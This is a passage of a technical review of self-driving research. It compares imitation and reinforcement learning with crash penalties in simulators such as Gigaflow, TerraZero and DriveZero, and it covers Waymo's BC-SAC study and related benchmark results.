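
Making the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model lets them react to some extent, but the recorded human driving may then no longer fit the traffic. Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 15 seconds each, scores driving out of 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying the rules. The DriveZero team at the carmaker Xiaomi reports that replaying the human driver's path scores 93.5 when the traffic is also replayed, but only 80.3 when the other cars follow the model.

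DriveZero's training program must also handle vehicles that enter a recording late. By then the policy's car may have left the human driver's path, and a new vehicle could appear on top of it. The program therefore adds the vehicle only if the policy's car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of the recorded position and direction, and if the new vehicle would not hit anything visible. This prevents false crashes, but a car that strays from the recorded path may meet less traffic than it should.

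### Making danger more common

Most recorded scenes contain little danger, so a developer can select the ones most likely to end in a collision, much as Waymo did when it trained on its hardest scenarios. If 1% of the scenes cause 80% of a policy's crashes, training on those scenes alone would make crashes 80 times as common during training.

To find scenes where the policy fails, the program has to run the policy through the whole collection of scenes or train a separate model to predict danger. The selection goes out of date as the policy improves. It also misrepresents ordinary traffic. If every pedestrian in the selected scenes steps into the road, the car may learn to stop for anyone standing on the pavement.

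Importance weighting corrects this distortion by giving less weight to events that the simulation deliberately makes more common. Suppose all of a policy's accidents involve a speeding oncoming driver. Such a driver appears on one trip in 1,000, and the policy crashes on 1% of those trips, which again gives one accident in 100,000 trips. The program simulates 10,000 trips that all include a speeding driver and divides each return by 1,000.

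The program now encounters about 100 accidents, and each counts for 100 points instead of 100,000. Accidents still lower the average by 1 point, but the variance falls from about 100,000 to about 100. The program simulates ordinary trips separately to calculate the rest of the average.

The correction depends on knowing how common speeding drivers really are. If the program assumes they appear on one trip in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 500, it gives their accidents half the weight they should have. Accidents whose causes nobody thought to include remain as rare as before.

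An adversarial method trains other road users to create dangerous situations. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre near a self-driving car. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest, so the simulated drivers learned only from moments that could affect safety. They also weighted the results to match how often real drivers behave dangerously. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They wanted to measure a car's safety, but the same idea can provide failures for training.

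An adversary can easily create crashes that the car has no way to escape. Every action then leads to the same crash, so the policy learns nothing from the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that 20% of their policy's infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car's attempts to avoid them. They thought a policy could prevent these collisions only by drastically overfitting to such scenarios.

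### Rebuilding what the camera sees

A simulator that represents vehicles as boxes on a map is enough for a policy that receives the position of every vehicle. A policy that drives from camera images also needs images of what the cameras would show after a mistake. Developers can produce these by rebuilding a recorded street in three dimensions and rendering it from the car's new position, or by generating them with a world model like comma.ai's.

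NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, which runs closed-loop reinforcement learning in the AlpaSim simulator and exposes unusual failures that fixed recordings miss. An NVIDIA announcement in Pipeline lists tools for rebuilding scenes from sensor data and generating photorealistic new ones.

Simulators that render photorealistic images run at only tens of frames per second, according to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own simulator uses boxes instead and handles 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one server processor. An agent-step is one road user advancing by one time step.

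According to *Pictura* (2026), neither game-engine graphics nor reconstructed scenes allow nearly as many parallel simulations as self-play needs. Drawing the lanes and vehicles from the camera's viewpoint, without realistic surfaces, takes less computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* also trains on simplified images, and it saves more time by using a form of DAgger instead of reinforcement learning.

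Rebuilt scenes also tend to be least reliable in the places a car would go when it fails. The original camera recorded the view from the middle of the lane, so the program has to fill in much of what a car would see as it slid towards a wall. A world model has a similar problem if it was trained on recordings with hardly any crashes.

Simulated images can still help. DriveZero added 237,000 simulated scenes to the training data for its camera-only system, and the system's score on navhard, a difficult test, rose from 51.5 to 57.1. The improvement came from the part of the test that moves the car away from its recorded position, where the score rose from 60.8 to 69.1. On the original scenes, the score fell slightly, from 84.1 to 82.3. The camera system learned by copying a teacher in the simulated scenes, so the result shows that unfamiliar situations are useful whether or not the training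 includes a penalty.

### When a safety driver takes over

Developers can collect failures on real roads without a simulator, but they can't cause crashes on purpose, and waiting for them takes too long. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of driving in San Francisco. Safety drivers take over far more often than cars crash, and each takeover marks a moment when the driver thought something was going wrong.

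Kendall and colleagues ended an episode when the driver took over, without adding a penalty. A developer can instead treat the policy's last actions as negative examples and the driver's correction as a positive one. In 2023, Zhenghao Peng, Bolei Zhou and colleagues trained a value network this way in simulation. When a person intervened, the network learned a value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the policy had proposed. Training then spread these values to earlier situations, so the method needed no reward function.

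A takeover is weaker evidence of failure than a crash because it prevents the outcome that would have shown whether the driver was right to intervene. If a nervous driver takes over at every narrow gap, a policy trained on those takeovers will learn to avoid narrow gaps. The developer can replay the situation in a simulator to see whether a crash would have followed, but the result depends on how the simulated traffic behaves.

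The timing of a takeover is also imprecise. If the driver needs a second to notice a mistake and the policy makes ten decisions a second, the policy will have made ten more decisions before the takeover. Some of these may have been sensible attempts to recover, and a program that penalises only the last few may miss the original mistake. Drivers also don't take over in response to dangers they fail to see, so takeovers leave those dangers unlabelled.

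### Gigaflow

Self-play avoids the need to record dangerous traffic, because copies of the policy create it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a form of self-play in 2016 to teach cars to merge. They split the cars into two groups and trained one while keeping the other's policy fixed, then swapped the groups' roles, and repeated this for ten rounds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play on a far larger scale in Gigaflow.

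Each Gigaflow simulation places up to 150 road users at random points on one of eight synthetic maps, which together contain 136 kilometres of road. The program stretches, skews and mirrors the maps for variety and gives each road user a random destination. One network with six million weights controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

The designers did not script any dangerous situations. Much of the danger comes from the penalties for collisions, red lights and other faults, which the program randomises for each road user and gives to the network as an input. Some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A driver can see the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their penalties or destinations, so it has to learn to cope with reckless drivers without knowing in advance which ones they are.

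Gigaflow's eight processors simulate 38,400 of these worlds at once. Together they produce 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour, for less than $5 per million kilometres. A full training run takes under ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, so it costs less than $8,000.

This speed makes the variance problem much easier to manage. With one accident per 100,000 trips, measuring the average return to within 0.1 took 10 million trips. At 10 kilometres a trip, Gigaflow could simulate them in about 14 hours for less than $500. But with one accident per billion trips and a penalty of a billion, the same measurement would take about 16 years and cost up to $5 million, and it would have to be repeated as the policy changed during training.

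As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes routine, such as driving straight between junctions. The value network predicts the return from these moments accurately, so their advantages are close to zero. The training program discards up to 80% of its samples, starting with those whose advantages are closest to zero. The remaining samples include unexpectedly good decisions as well as bad ones.

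Discarding moments with near-zero advantage saves time on training but not on simulation, because the program has to simulate a moment before it can discard it. Which moments it discards also depends on the value network. If the network wrongly rates a risky manoeuvre as safe and no crash follows, the advantage may be close to zero and the program may discard the sample.

The cars learned to avoid crashes long before they learned to get through difficult traffic. In one test, an obstruction narrowed a motorway from several lanes to one. After 100 million training steps, counting one step for each road user, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction. It took 100 billion steps for all of them to get through reliably, and a trillion in a harder test where three streams of traffic had to merge without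 traffic lights.

The value network had also learned to give a low value to dangerous situations before a collision, such as standing still in front of a moving vehicle or taking a sharp bend too fast. The policy could therefore learn from near misses, which the variance argument does not account for.

In a long test after training, the cars averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the noise in the cars' movements, let the policy make decisions more often and set every driver's penalties to prioritise safety. The result shows that copies of the policy can share a road for a long time without crashing when they all prioritise safety. It can't be compared directly with the human figure of 829,000 kilometres, because human drivers share the road with other human drivers.

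At that rate, an hour of simulation would produce only two or three incidents. The noise and reckless drivers in training should produce many more, which is a good reason to train the policy in worse traffic than it will encounter in tests.

### TerraZero, DriveZero and OpenGigaflow

Three systems from 2026 build on Gigaflow's approach. The table gives their scores on val14 when the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

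| System | Main source of danger in training | Processors | Val14 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Copies of the policy with random penalties | 8 | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Copies of the policy, plus scripted hazards | 16 | 94.19 |
| DriveZero's teacher | Recorded scenes with replayed or rule-based traffic | 96 | 94.25 |
| OpenGigaflow | Copies of the policy on synthetic maps | 1 | Matches the others, according to its developers |

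Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, wanted TerraZero to practise with hazards that Gigaflow left out. Gigaflow's stationary obstacles were all immobile vehicles, and it had no construction zones or pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. TerraZero adds both, along with clusters of crashed cars and vehicles parked at the kerb. It takes its road layouts from real maps but places the traffic at random, so one map can produce a huge number of situations. It also hides the destination from 30% of the cars, which must still drive sensibly.

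TerraZero's training program repeats surprising stretches of driving more often, instead of only discarding routine ones. It draws each stretch with a probability of

P ∝ (sum of absolute advantages)^α,

and multiplies its effect on the weights by a factor proportional to P^(−β). If α and β are both 1, a stretch with ten times the total advantage appears ten times as often, but each appearance counts for a tenth as much. This is the same correction as in the example with speeding drivers. TerraZero raises β during training, so it starts with more emphasis on surprising moments and moves towards a full correction.

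Val14 contains mostly ordinary driving, and even the hand-written planner PDM-Closed scores 92.1 on it. InterPlan is a better test of what scripted hazards add because it alters nuPlan scenes to include construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes. TerraZero scored 70.87 on InterPlan's 80 scenarios, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner and 42 for PDM-Closed.

Wu and colleagues attribute this lead to the scripted hazards. That is plausible, but they had no InterPlan score for Gigaflow to compare with TerraZero's. They also note that the test situations resemble those TerraZero had practised. The result is therefore better evidence of how well designers can prepare a policy for known hazards than of how it copes with unknown ones. On a larger set of 335 scenarios, TerraZero scored lowest on progress, at 67.1 out of 100, and scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault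 collisions.

DriveZero's teacher starts from 922,703 recorded scenes and drives for up to 22 seconds in each. Half the scenes use replayed traffic and half use rule-based cars. At full scale, 96 processors run 196,608 simulations at once, and training takes about 21 hours. A collision or another serious failure ends the trip and brings a penalty. The ordinary reward is the product of six measures of safe, legal and comfortable driving.

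During driving, DriveZero also uses what the teacher has learned about danger. It samples up to 64 possible actions and scores each one by simulating the next five steps and adding the value network's estimate of what would follow. It replaces the policy's preferred action only if another scores higher by a set margin. This raised the val14 score from 94.25 to 94.53, and the average over six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57.

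The camera-only version of DriveZero scored 95.3 on the navtest benchmark, above the human drivers' 94.8. It scored higher because it made more progress, with a progress score of 92.5 against the humans' 87.5. It did slightly worse at avoiding collisions (99.2) and staying on the road (99.4), where the humans scored 100 on both. On HUGSIM, which uses rebuilt streets that respond to the car's driving, it scored 46.6 without any HUGSIM-specific training. That was the best result so far, but it leaves a lot of room for improvement.

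OpenGigaflow makes this kind of training available to researchers without a large computing budget. Charraut and colleagues say it matches Gigaflow's training recipe on one processor instead of eight. On eight newer processors, it handles 10.5 million agent-steps per second, compared with 2.8 million for TerraZero. The team has released the simulator, the training code and the trained models. Researchers needed an open version because Sisask and colleagues had tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with another open simulator and fallen short.

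### What simulation cannot supply

A simulator can produce only the failures that its rules allow. Cars in Gigaflow will never meet a construction worker, however far they drive, because its world contains none. TerraZero includes construction workers, but its designers could add only hazards they had thought of. Random variation can produce new combinations of familiar things, such as a parked lorry hiding a jaywalker, but it can't produce a flooded underpass or a police officer directing traffic if the simulator has no water or hand signals.

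Most self-play also leaves out failures of perception. Gigaflow adds some noise and hides some road users, but it still gives the policy measured positions and speeds. *Pictura* points out that hardly any sensors on a real car could supply such complete information. A camera may miss a pedestrian against a dark background, and a policy that always receives a list of nearby pedestrians never encounters that mistake. DriveZero's camera system has to find pedestrians itself, but the teacher it learns from does not have to.

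Human reactions are harder to simulate accurately than the physics of a moving car. If every simulated lorry brakes when a car pulls out, the policy will learn that pulling out is safe, even though it causes a crash when a real driver doesn't brake. If simulated drivers never give way, the policy may learn to wait at junctions where a real driver would have let it in. Simulating more of the same traffic would only strengthen either habit.

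*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can drift from human behaviour, which may make them unpredictable to people or unable to coordinate safely with them. Gigaflow scored 0.619 and TerraZero 0.632 in a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded driving, while the recorded human driving scored 0.722. One remedy is to add a small amount of human driving to the training. *SPACeR* instead rewards the policy for behaving like a separate model of human drivers, which again makes the result depend on recordings.

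Benchmarks can hide this problem, because their traffic often follows simple rules too. DriveZero tried self-play with its teacher policy and found little benefit on nuPlan, where the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Xiaomi still uses the self-play version on real roads, because copies of the policy interact more naturally than replayed or rule-based cars.

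## Measured comparisons of driving with and without penalties

A program can penalise a policy for crashing only if the policy has a chance to crash, so most projects that add penalties also start letting the policy drive in simulation. If the new policy crashes less than one trained by behaviour cloning, the cause may be the penalty or the practice. DAgger, for example, lets a policy practise and can teach it to recover from its own mistakes without penalising any of them.

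### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A clean test would train the same policy twice in the same simulator, with the same starting weights, recordings and number of training steps, but set the penalty to zero in one run. It would repeat both runs several times, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with noticeably different crash rates. It would also measure how far the cars drove, since a car can avoid most crashes by barely moving.

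| | No penalty for failures | Penalty for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from recordings | Behaviour cloning | Cloning with a collision loss, as in ChauffeurNet |
| Learns from its own driving | DAgger, adversarial imitation | Reinforcement learning with crash penalties |

Most studies compare behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, which differ in more than the use of penalties. To isolate the effect of the penalty, a study has to compare two policies that differ only in whether they were trained with one.

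ChauffeurNet compared training with and without penalties for a model that learned from recorded driving, and found that adding a collision loss was not enough on its own. Cao and colleagues made the same comparison for racing policies that practised with DAgger, and their learned penalty improved driving substantially. This is good evidence that a penalty can improve on practice alone. But race tracks have no other traffic, and the evidence from city driving is less clear.

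### Waymo's four policies

Lu and colleagues' study is unusually informative because it included a policy that practised in simulation without penalties. They split more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco into 10-second segments, and used 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. In the simulator, each policy controlled one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

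Most city driving is uneventful, so the researchers needed a way to find difficult segments. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 labelled examples to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in a given segment, then used it to rank 4 million segments from a different period. The hardest 1% supplied 40,000 segments for training and 1,200 for testing, and the hardest 10% supplied 400,000 and 19,000.

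One policy learned by behaviour cloning alone, and another learned in the simulator with MGAIL, a form of adversarial imitation. A third used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, and learned only from penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The combined method, BC-SAC, used the same penalties but also copied human driving, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates.

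Training on the hardest 10% of segments worked best overall. It gave these failure rates, averaged over three runs:

| Policy | Practises in simulation | Penalties | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Route progress (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | Yes | No | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
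| SAC | Yes | Yes | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | Yes | Yes | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1% of driving segments, BC-SAC failed 55% less often than behaviour cloning. MGAIL, which was trained without penalties, achieved about half of that improvement. MGAIL failed on 4.21% of segments and BC-SAC on 2.59%. Lu and colleagues report this 38% reduction, which is the best available estimate of what the penalties added. In a test set of 1,200 segments, that is about 31 failures instead of 51.

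The estimate is still rough. MGAIL's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points on the hardest 1%. MGAIL also learns to imitate in a different way from BC-SAC, so the penalties are not the only difference between them. The same is true of behaviour cloning, because the cloned policy chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC could choose any values in between.

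Choosing harder training scenes helped almost as much as adding penalties. MGAIL, trained without penalties on all 6.4 million segments, failed on 7.28% of the hardest 1% of scenes. Training it on only the hardest 10% of segments cut this to 4.21%. BC-SAC, which adds penalties, failed on 3.72% when trained on all the segments.

Penalties also seemed to reduce the amount of data the policy needed. When the training set was cut by a factor of ten, to the 40,000 hardest segments, behaviour cloning's failure rate on ordinary test segments rose from 3.64% to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's rose only from 2.81% to 3.38%. However, BC-SAC's route progress fell to 75% and varied widely between runs.

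Across all scenarios, the penalties brought no measurable safety benefit. MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC (2.45% against 2.81%), though the gap is about as large as the typical variation between runs. MGAIL also covered more of the route. Dividing each failure rate by route progress gives about 2.5 failures for MGAIL and 3.2 for BC-SAC over the distance human drivers covered in 100 segments.

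Oddly, BC-SAC failed more often across all scenarios than on the hardest 10%. The "all" test set came from a different period, which may explain part of this. The replayed traffic may explain more, because the replayed cars can't brake for a policy that drives slower than the human did. SAC drove slowest and had the highest failure rate on ordinary segments. In one example from Lu and colleagues, it slows down in an intersection and the car behind hits it.

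### Which failures the penalties prevented

Lu and colleagues also sorted failures by type in 80 scenarios sampled from the harder test sets. The counts add up to 40 for each policy, so they show what kinds of failure each policy had, but not which policy failed more often.

| Type of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clips something at the side while moving | 16 | 8 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
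| Leaves the road | 8 | 2 |
| Runs a red light and crashes | 2 | 1 |
| Enters another lane and crashes | 0 | 7 |
| Another car hits it after it departs from the recording | 6 | 15 |

Clipping collisions and road departures made up 24 of MGAIL's 40 failures but only 10 of BC-SAC's. Lu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only to look realistic doesn't detect a small collision during otherwise normal driving. In one of their examples, MGAIL hits a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC leaves enough room.

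BC-SAC had more crashes after entering another lane. Its reward had no term for lanes or red lights, so it could learn those rules only by imitation. A car can avoid a penalty by swerving away from one vehicle, even if that puts it in the wrong lane.

The last row of the table probably makes BC-SAC look worse than it is. If the same mix of failures held across the hardest 1%, leaving out that row would give failure rates of roughly 3.6% for MGAIL and 1.6% for BC-SAC. But a car that slows without warning is partly to blame when another car hits it from behind, and the simulation can't show whether a real driver would have braked in time.

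Lu and colleagues also varied the penalties while keeping everything else the same, using a tenth of the hard training data. Graded penalties, which grow as the car gets closer to danger, led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or road departure. Small safety margins helped, as did giving collisions and road departures similar weight. The policy did best when training balanced imitation and penalties. These tests isolate the effect of the penalty's design better than the main comparison isolates the effect of having a penalty at all, but the paper gives their results only as graphs.

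### Practice without penalties

If closed-loop practice explains much of the improvement in studies like Waymo's, it should also help a policy that receives no penalties. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, using an emergency absent from their recordings, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

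The researchers rebuilt 140 recorded street scenes in three dimensions and inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. A hand-written expert program, given advance information about what would happen, slowed down before the parked vehicle, braked when the pedestrian appeared and drove on once the way was clear. Each scene also had a control version with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian, so that a model could not do well by braking every time.

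Three existing driving models learned from the expert in two stages. In the open-loop stage, they copied the expert's plans along the expert's path. After each of five rounds, the program measured how often the model's plans hit the pedestrian at each level of difficulty, and produced more scenes at the levels where the model failed most. In the closed-loop stage, the models drove and the expert corrected them, as in DAgger. Failures affected which examples the models saw, but the training used no rewards.

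The researchers then let each model drive through 163 new test scenes:

| Model | Stage | Hits the pedestrian | Gets past safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Before training | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| | After open-loop stage | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| | After closed-loop stage | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Before training | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| | After open-loop stage | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| | After closed-loop stage | 4.9% | 85.9% |
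| LAW | Before training | 0% | 0% |
| | After open-loop stage | 0% | 22.7% |
| | After closed-loop stage | 1.8% | 42.3% |

Practice improved all three models without any penalties. AutoVLA's open-loop stage raised the share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian on fixed recordings from 26% to 58%, but it also made the model hit the pedestrian twice as often when it drove. The closed-loop stage then cut those collisions by more than four-fifths. If that stage had included a crash penalty, it would have been easy to credit the penalty with the improvement.

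Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size van on a closed track. Someone pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle, and the model passed if the safety driver didn't have to brake to avoid the dummy. The original model passed one of five trials. The model passed four of five after the open-loop stage, but only two of five after the closed-loop stage, although that last version had done best in simulation.

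The difference lay mostly in how fast the van was going when the dummy appeared. After the open-loop stage, its median speed at that moment was 2.87 metres a second, which left it 3.6 seconds from the dummy's path. After the closed-loop stage, it was going 4.36 metres a second and had 1.9 seconds, the same as before any training. The researchers suggest that the closed-loop stage may have optimized the first half-second of each plan but made the rest worse. The simulator carried out only that first part before getting a new plan, whereas on the van the model took about 0.8 seconds to respond.

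Five trials per model are too few to settle much. If two equally good models passed five of their ten trials between them, chance would produce a split of four to one or wider about a fifth of the time. A gap as large as the one between the two trained versions would appear by chance about half the time. The track test is a warning that a policy can improve in simulation without improving on the road, but it doesn't show which kind of training is better.

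### Adding practice and penalties together

Several other studies compare a cloned policy with one that was trained with both closed-loop practice and penalties. They can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of penalties, but they show how large the combined effect is in different settings.

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) asked in *IGDrivSim* whether penalties help because a car doesn't perceive the same things as a human driver. A person who can see 100 metres ahead may drive quickly, but a car that copies this behaviour in fog will go too fast for what it can see. No recording shows the car how to drive more cautiously, but a penalty for crashing could teach it to do so.

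The researchers trained policies on 152,808 recorded scenes of about nine seconds each and tested them on 44,097 others, with the recorded traffic replayed. One version learned by behaviour cloning. The other also drove in simulation and lost one point for each time step in which it overlapped another vehicle and one for each step off the road. The researchers then restricted what the car could see. The table gives the share of scenes with at least one collision or road departure, averaged over three runs.

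| What the car perceives | Collisions, cloning | Collisions, with penalties | Road departures, cloning | Road departures, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recorded scene | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Its own position, with errors of about 3 metres | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Other vehicles, each hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Everything within 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
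| Everything within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120-degree cone reaching 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The penalised policies did better in almost every comparison. They had 14% to 40% fewer road departures, but at most 6% fewer scenes with a collision. Even the best policy collided in about a fifth of its scenes, so all of them drove poorly.

If the difference in perception were the main reason that penalties help, they should help most when the car sees least. Road departures fit this prediction, since penalties reduced them most when the car could see only 4 metres around it. The pattern for collisions is closer to the opposite. Penalties reduced them by about one percentage point when the car could see the whole scene, and by almost nothing when it could see 4 metres. A car that detects another vehicle only 4 metres away may have no time to avoid it, however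 heavily the collision is penalized.

With the narrow cone, the penalties also shortened collisions. The share of time the car spent overlapping another vehicle fell from 5.7% to 3.7%, while the share of scenes with a collision hardly changed. In this simulator, a car can pass through another one and drive on. Since the policy lost a point for every step of contact, it could lose fewer points by getting out of a collision sooner.

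Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, found a larger effect on collisions, but against a weaker baseline. In *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), an imitation model proposes several paths and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses one. A separate network estimates each path's risk. If any paths are below a risk limit, the policy picks the most useful of them. Otherwise, it picks the path with the lowest estimated risk. The method therefore scores collisions separately from usefulness, much like methods that set a limit on crashes.

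In the same simulator that Grislain and colleagues used, collision violations fell from 41.3% for the imitation model to 16.8% for the full method, but off-road violations rose from 14.2% to 21.7%. Booher and colleagues attribute the off-road problem to the imitation model, whose small heading errors build up until all the paths it proposes may lead off the road, leaving no good path to choose.

The imitation model also drove poorly. It is designed to predict where road users will go, and when it controlled the car, it strayed an average of 30 metres from where the human had been. The full method stayed within 1.6 metres on average. Much of the drop in collisions may be due to the car staying closer to the human's path.

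Nuro's own test used 30,000 difficult scenes, again with traffic that could not react. The cloned policy scores exactly 100 for both collisions and getting stuck, so the figures are almost certainly relative to it. If so, the full method had 18% fewer collisions and got stuck 45% less often. With hand-written backup plans added to the list of paths, it got stuck 83% less often but had only 12% fewer collisions. Booher and colleagues say these results gave them the confidence to run their policies on public roads, but they report no measurements from those drives.

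### Longer routes

Short test scenes can hide the value of practice, because a policy that drifts slowly may not get into trouble within ten seconds. Shi and colleagues tested their model, CLEAR, on 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. They first trained it on 3.1 million examples of expert driving. They then froze most of the network and used reinforcement learning to teach it to correct its planned path and speed, with a reward that combined route progress with penalties. This stage used 64 simulators running at once for about six days.

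The imitation-only model covered 21% of the average route and completed none without failing. After reinforcement learning, it covered 47% and succeeded on nine routes (25%). The driving score, which is route progress reduced for each infraction, rose from 18.4 to 39.9.

Most of that rise came from the model driving further. Comparing average scores with average route progress suggests that it lost about 13% of its points to infractions before reinforcement learning and about 16% after. Since it drove more than twice as far afterwards, it probably committed fewer infractions per kilometre. But the model was also rewarded for progress, and Shi and colleagues didn't train a version without penalties, so their results don't show how much the penalties contributed.

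On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes that average only 150 metres, the gain almost disappeared. An earlier imitation model of nearly the same design succeeded on 67.3% of routes, and the matching version of CLEAR on 68.2%, a difference of two routes. CLEAR scored higher than the earlier model at giving way (69.0% against 53.3%) and overtaking (66.0% against 57.0%). It scored lower at emergency braking (83.4% against 88.3%) and at obeying traffic signs (67.9% against 82.5%), even though the reward penalised running red lights and stop signs.

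After reinforcement learning with 10 million samples instead of 100 million, the model drove worse than it had with imitation alone. Its driving score on the long routes fell from 18.4 to 12.7. The shorter run also used smaller batches, and its training did not stabilize, so the number of samples may not be the only cause. Someone who saw only this run might conclude that penalties harm driving.

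### Taking the collision penalty away

Another way to measure a penalty's effect is to remove it from a complete reward. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *DriveVLM-RL* to test whether a car could learn to avoid collisions without being penalized for them. They trained policies in a small CARLA town with 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians.

The reward depends on danger estimates from models that link images with text. One model compares a top-down picture of the scene with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. When a pedestrian, cyclist or animal is in view, a larger model generates a written description of the risk from several camera frames. The more dangerous the scene appears, the lower the speed that earns the most reward. The full version also includes a large penalty for a collision.

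Huang and colleagues also ran the test on two other rewards. VLM-RL, their earlier design, uses only the fixed sentences, and ChatScene-PPO mainly rewards smooth driving. The table shows the results on ten test routes, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Success with penalty | Success without | Collisions per trip with penalty | Collisions per trip without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
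| VLM-RL | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Removing the penalty made almost no difference. With 30 test trips for each entry, the drop from 57% to 50% is only two trips, and ChatScene-PPO improved by the same amount. The average collision speed fell for all three rewards, but it varied so much between runs that this is probably chance.

Removing the lump-sum penalty left much of the deterrent in place, so this result doesn't mean that penalties for failure are useless. During training, a collision with another vehicle still ended the trip, so the car could earn no further reward. DriveVLM-RL's reward also still fell when the car drove fast near a pedestrian. In this small test, adding a lump-sum penalty to these signals made little difference.

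When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, they also stopped ending training trips when the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, which did weaken the deterrent against those collisions. At the end of training, 27% of DriveVLM-RL's recent trips included at least one such collision, compared with 34% for VLM-RL and 33% for ChatScene-PPO. The more detailed description of danger may have helped, but a car with a 27% rate has not learned to avoid these collisions. The paper doesn't report the rate for training with the penalty, which would be the most important comparison.

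### How much penalties help, and what they cost

Penalties helped most in rare, dangerous scenes and with errors that look almost like good driving, such as passing too close to a parked car. In Waymo's comparison, the gain there was about 38%, with practice held roughly fixed. The effect was much larger in the better-controlled racing experiment, where the problem was easier to define. Gains were smallest where the policy could already do well by imitation or where another part of the reward already discouraged crashing. No study of city traffic has yet trained the same policy with and without penalties while keeping everything else the same, so the 38% figure is plausible but not precise.

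How much penalties reduce a policy's progress depends heavily on what else the policy learns from. Huang and colleagues tested a policy whose only signal was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On the test routes, it travelled an average of 1.5 metres and never reached its destination. Waymo's SAC policy, which also had no reward for progress, covered 71% of the human's distance, probably because it started each segment in moving traffic. Adding imitation raised this to 88%.

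When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress to BC-SAC, the car recovered much of the remaining loss, covering significantly more of its route without a major increase in failures. A large progress reward made it less safe. Their 88% therefore reflects a choice they made in order to study safety, and a team building a product could have chosen differently. Nuro's method, which rewards progress and treats risk separately, got stuck less often than the cloned policy.

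Demonstrations can also make a model too cautious. Before its extra training, the LAW model in Luo and colleagues' study never hit a pedestrian because it barely moved. When they removed scenes without pedestrians from ReCogDrive's training, the share of its plans that avoided a collision rose from 75% to 94%. But on a street with a parked vehicle and nobody behind it, its plans covered only 22% of the expert's distance, down from 67%. The model had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, even though its training included no penalty for crashing.

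## Faults that penalties cause and how to detect them

Some policies learn to stay parked, because a parked car can avoid every penalty. Others keep moving and rarely crash, but drive in ways that passengers and other road users would not accept.

### Cars that stop, creep or never set off

Freezing usually begins early in training, because an untrained policy fails far more often than it succeeds. Suppose that when it accelerates, it reaches its goal 5% of the time and hits something 60% of the time. With the values that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2025, 1 point for the goal and −0.75 for a collision, accelerating earns −0.40 on average and staying put earns 0. They explain that the value network becomes too pessimistic, most advantages turn negative, and training makes acceleration less likely. As a result, the cars learn to stay on the road by not moving.

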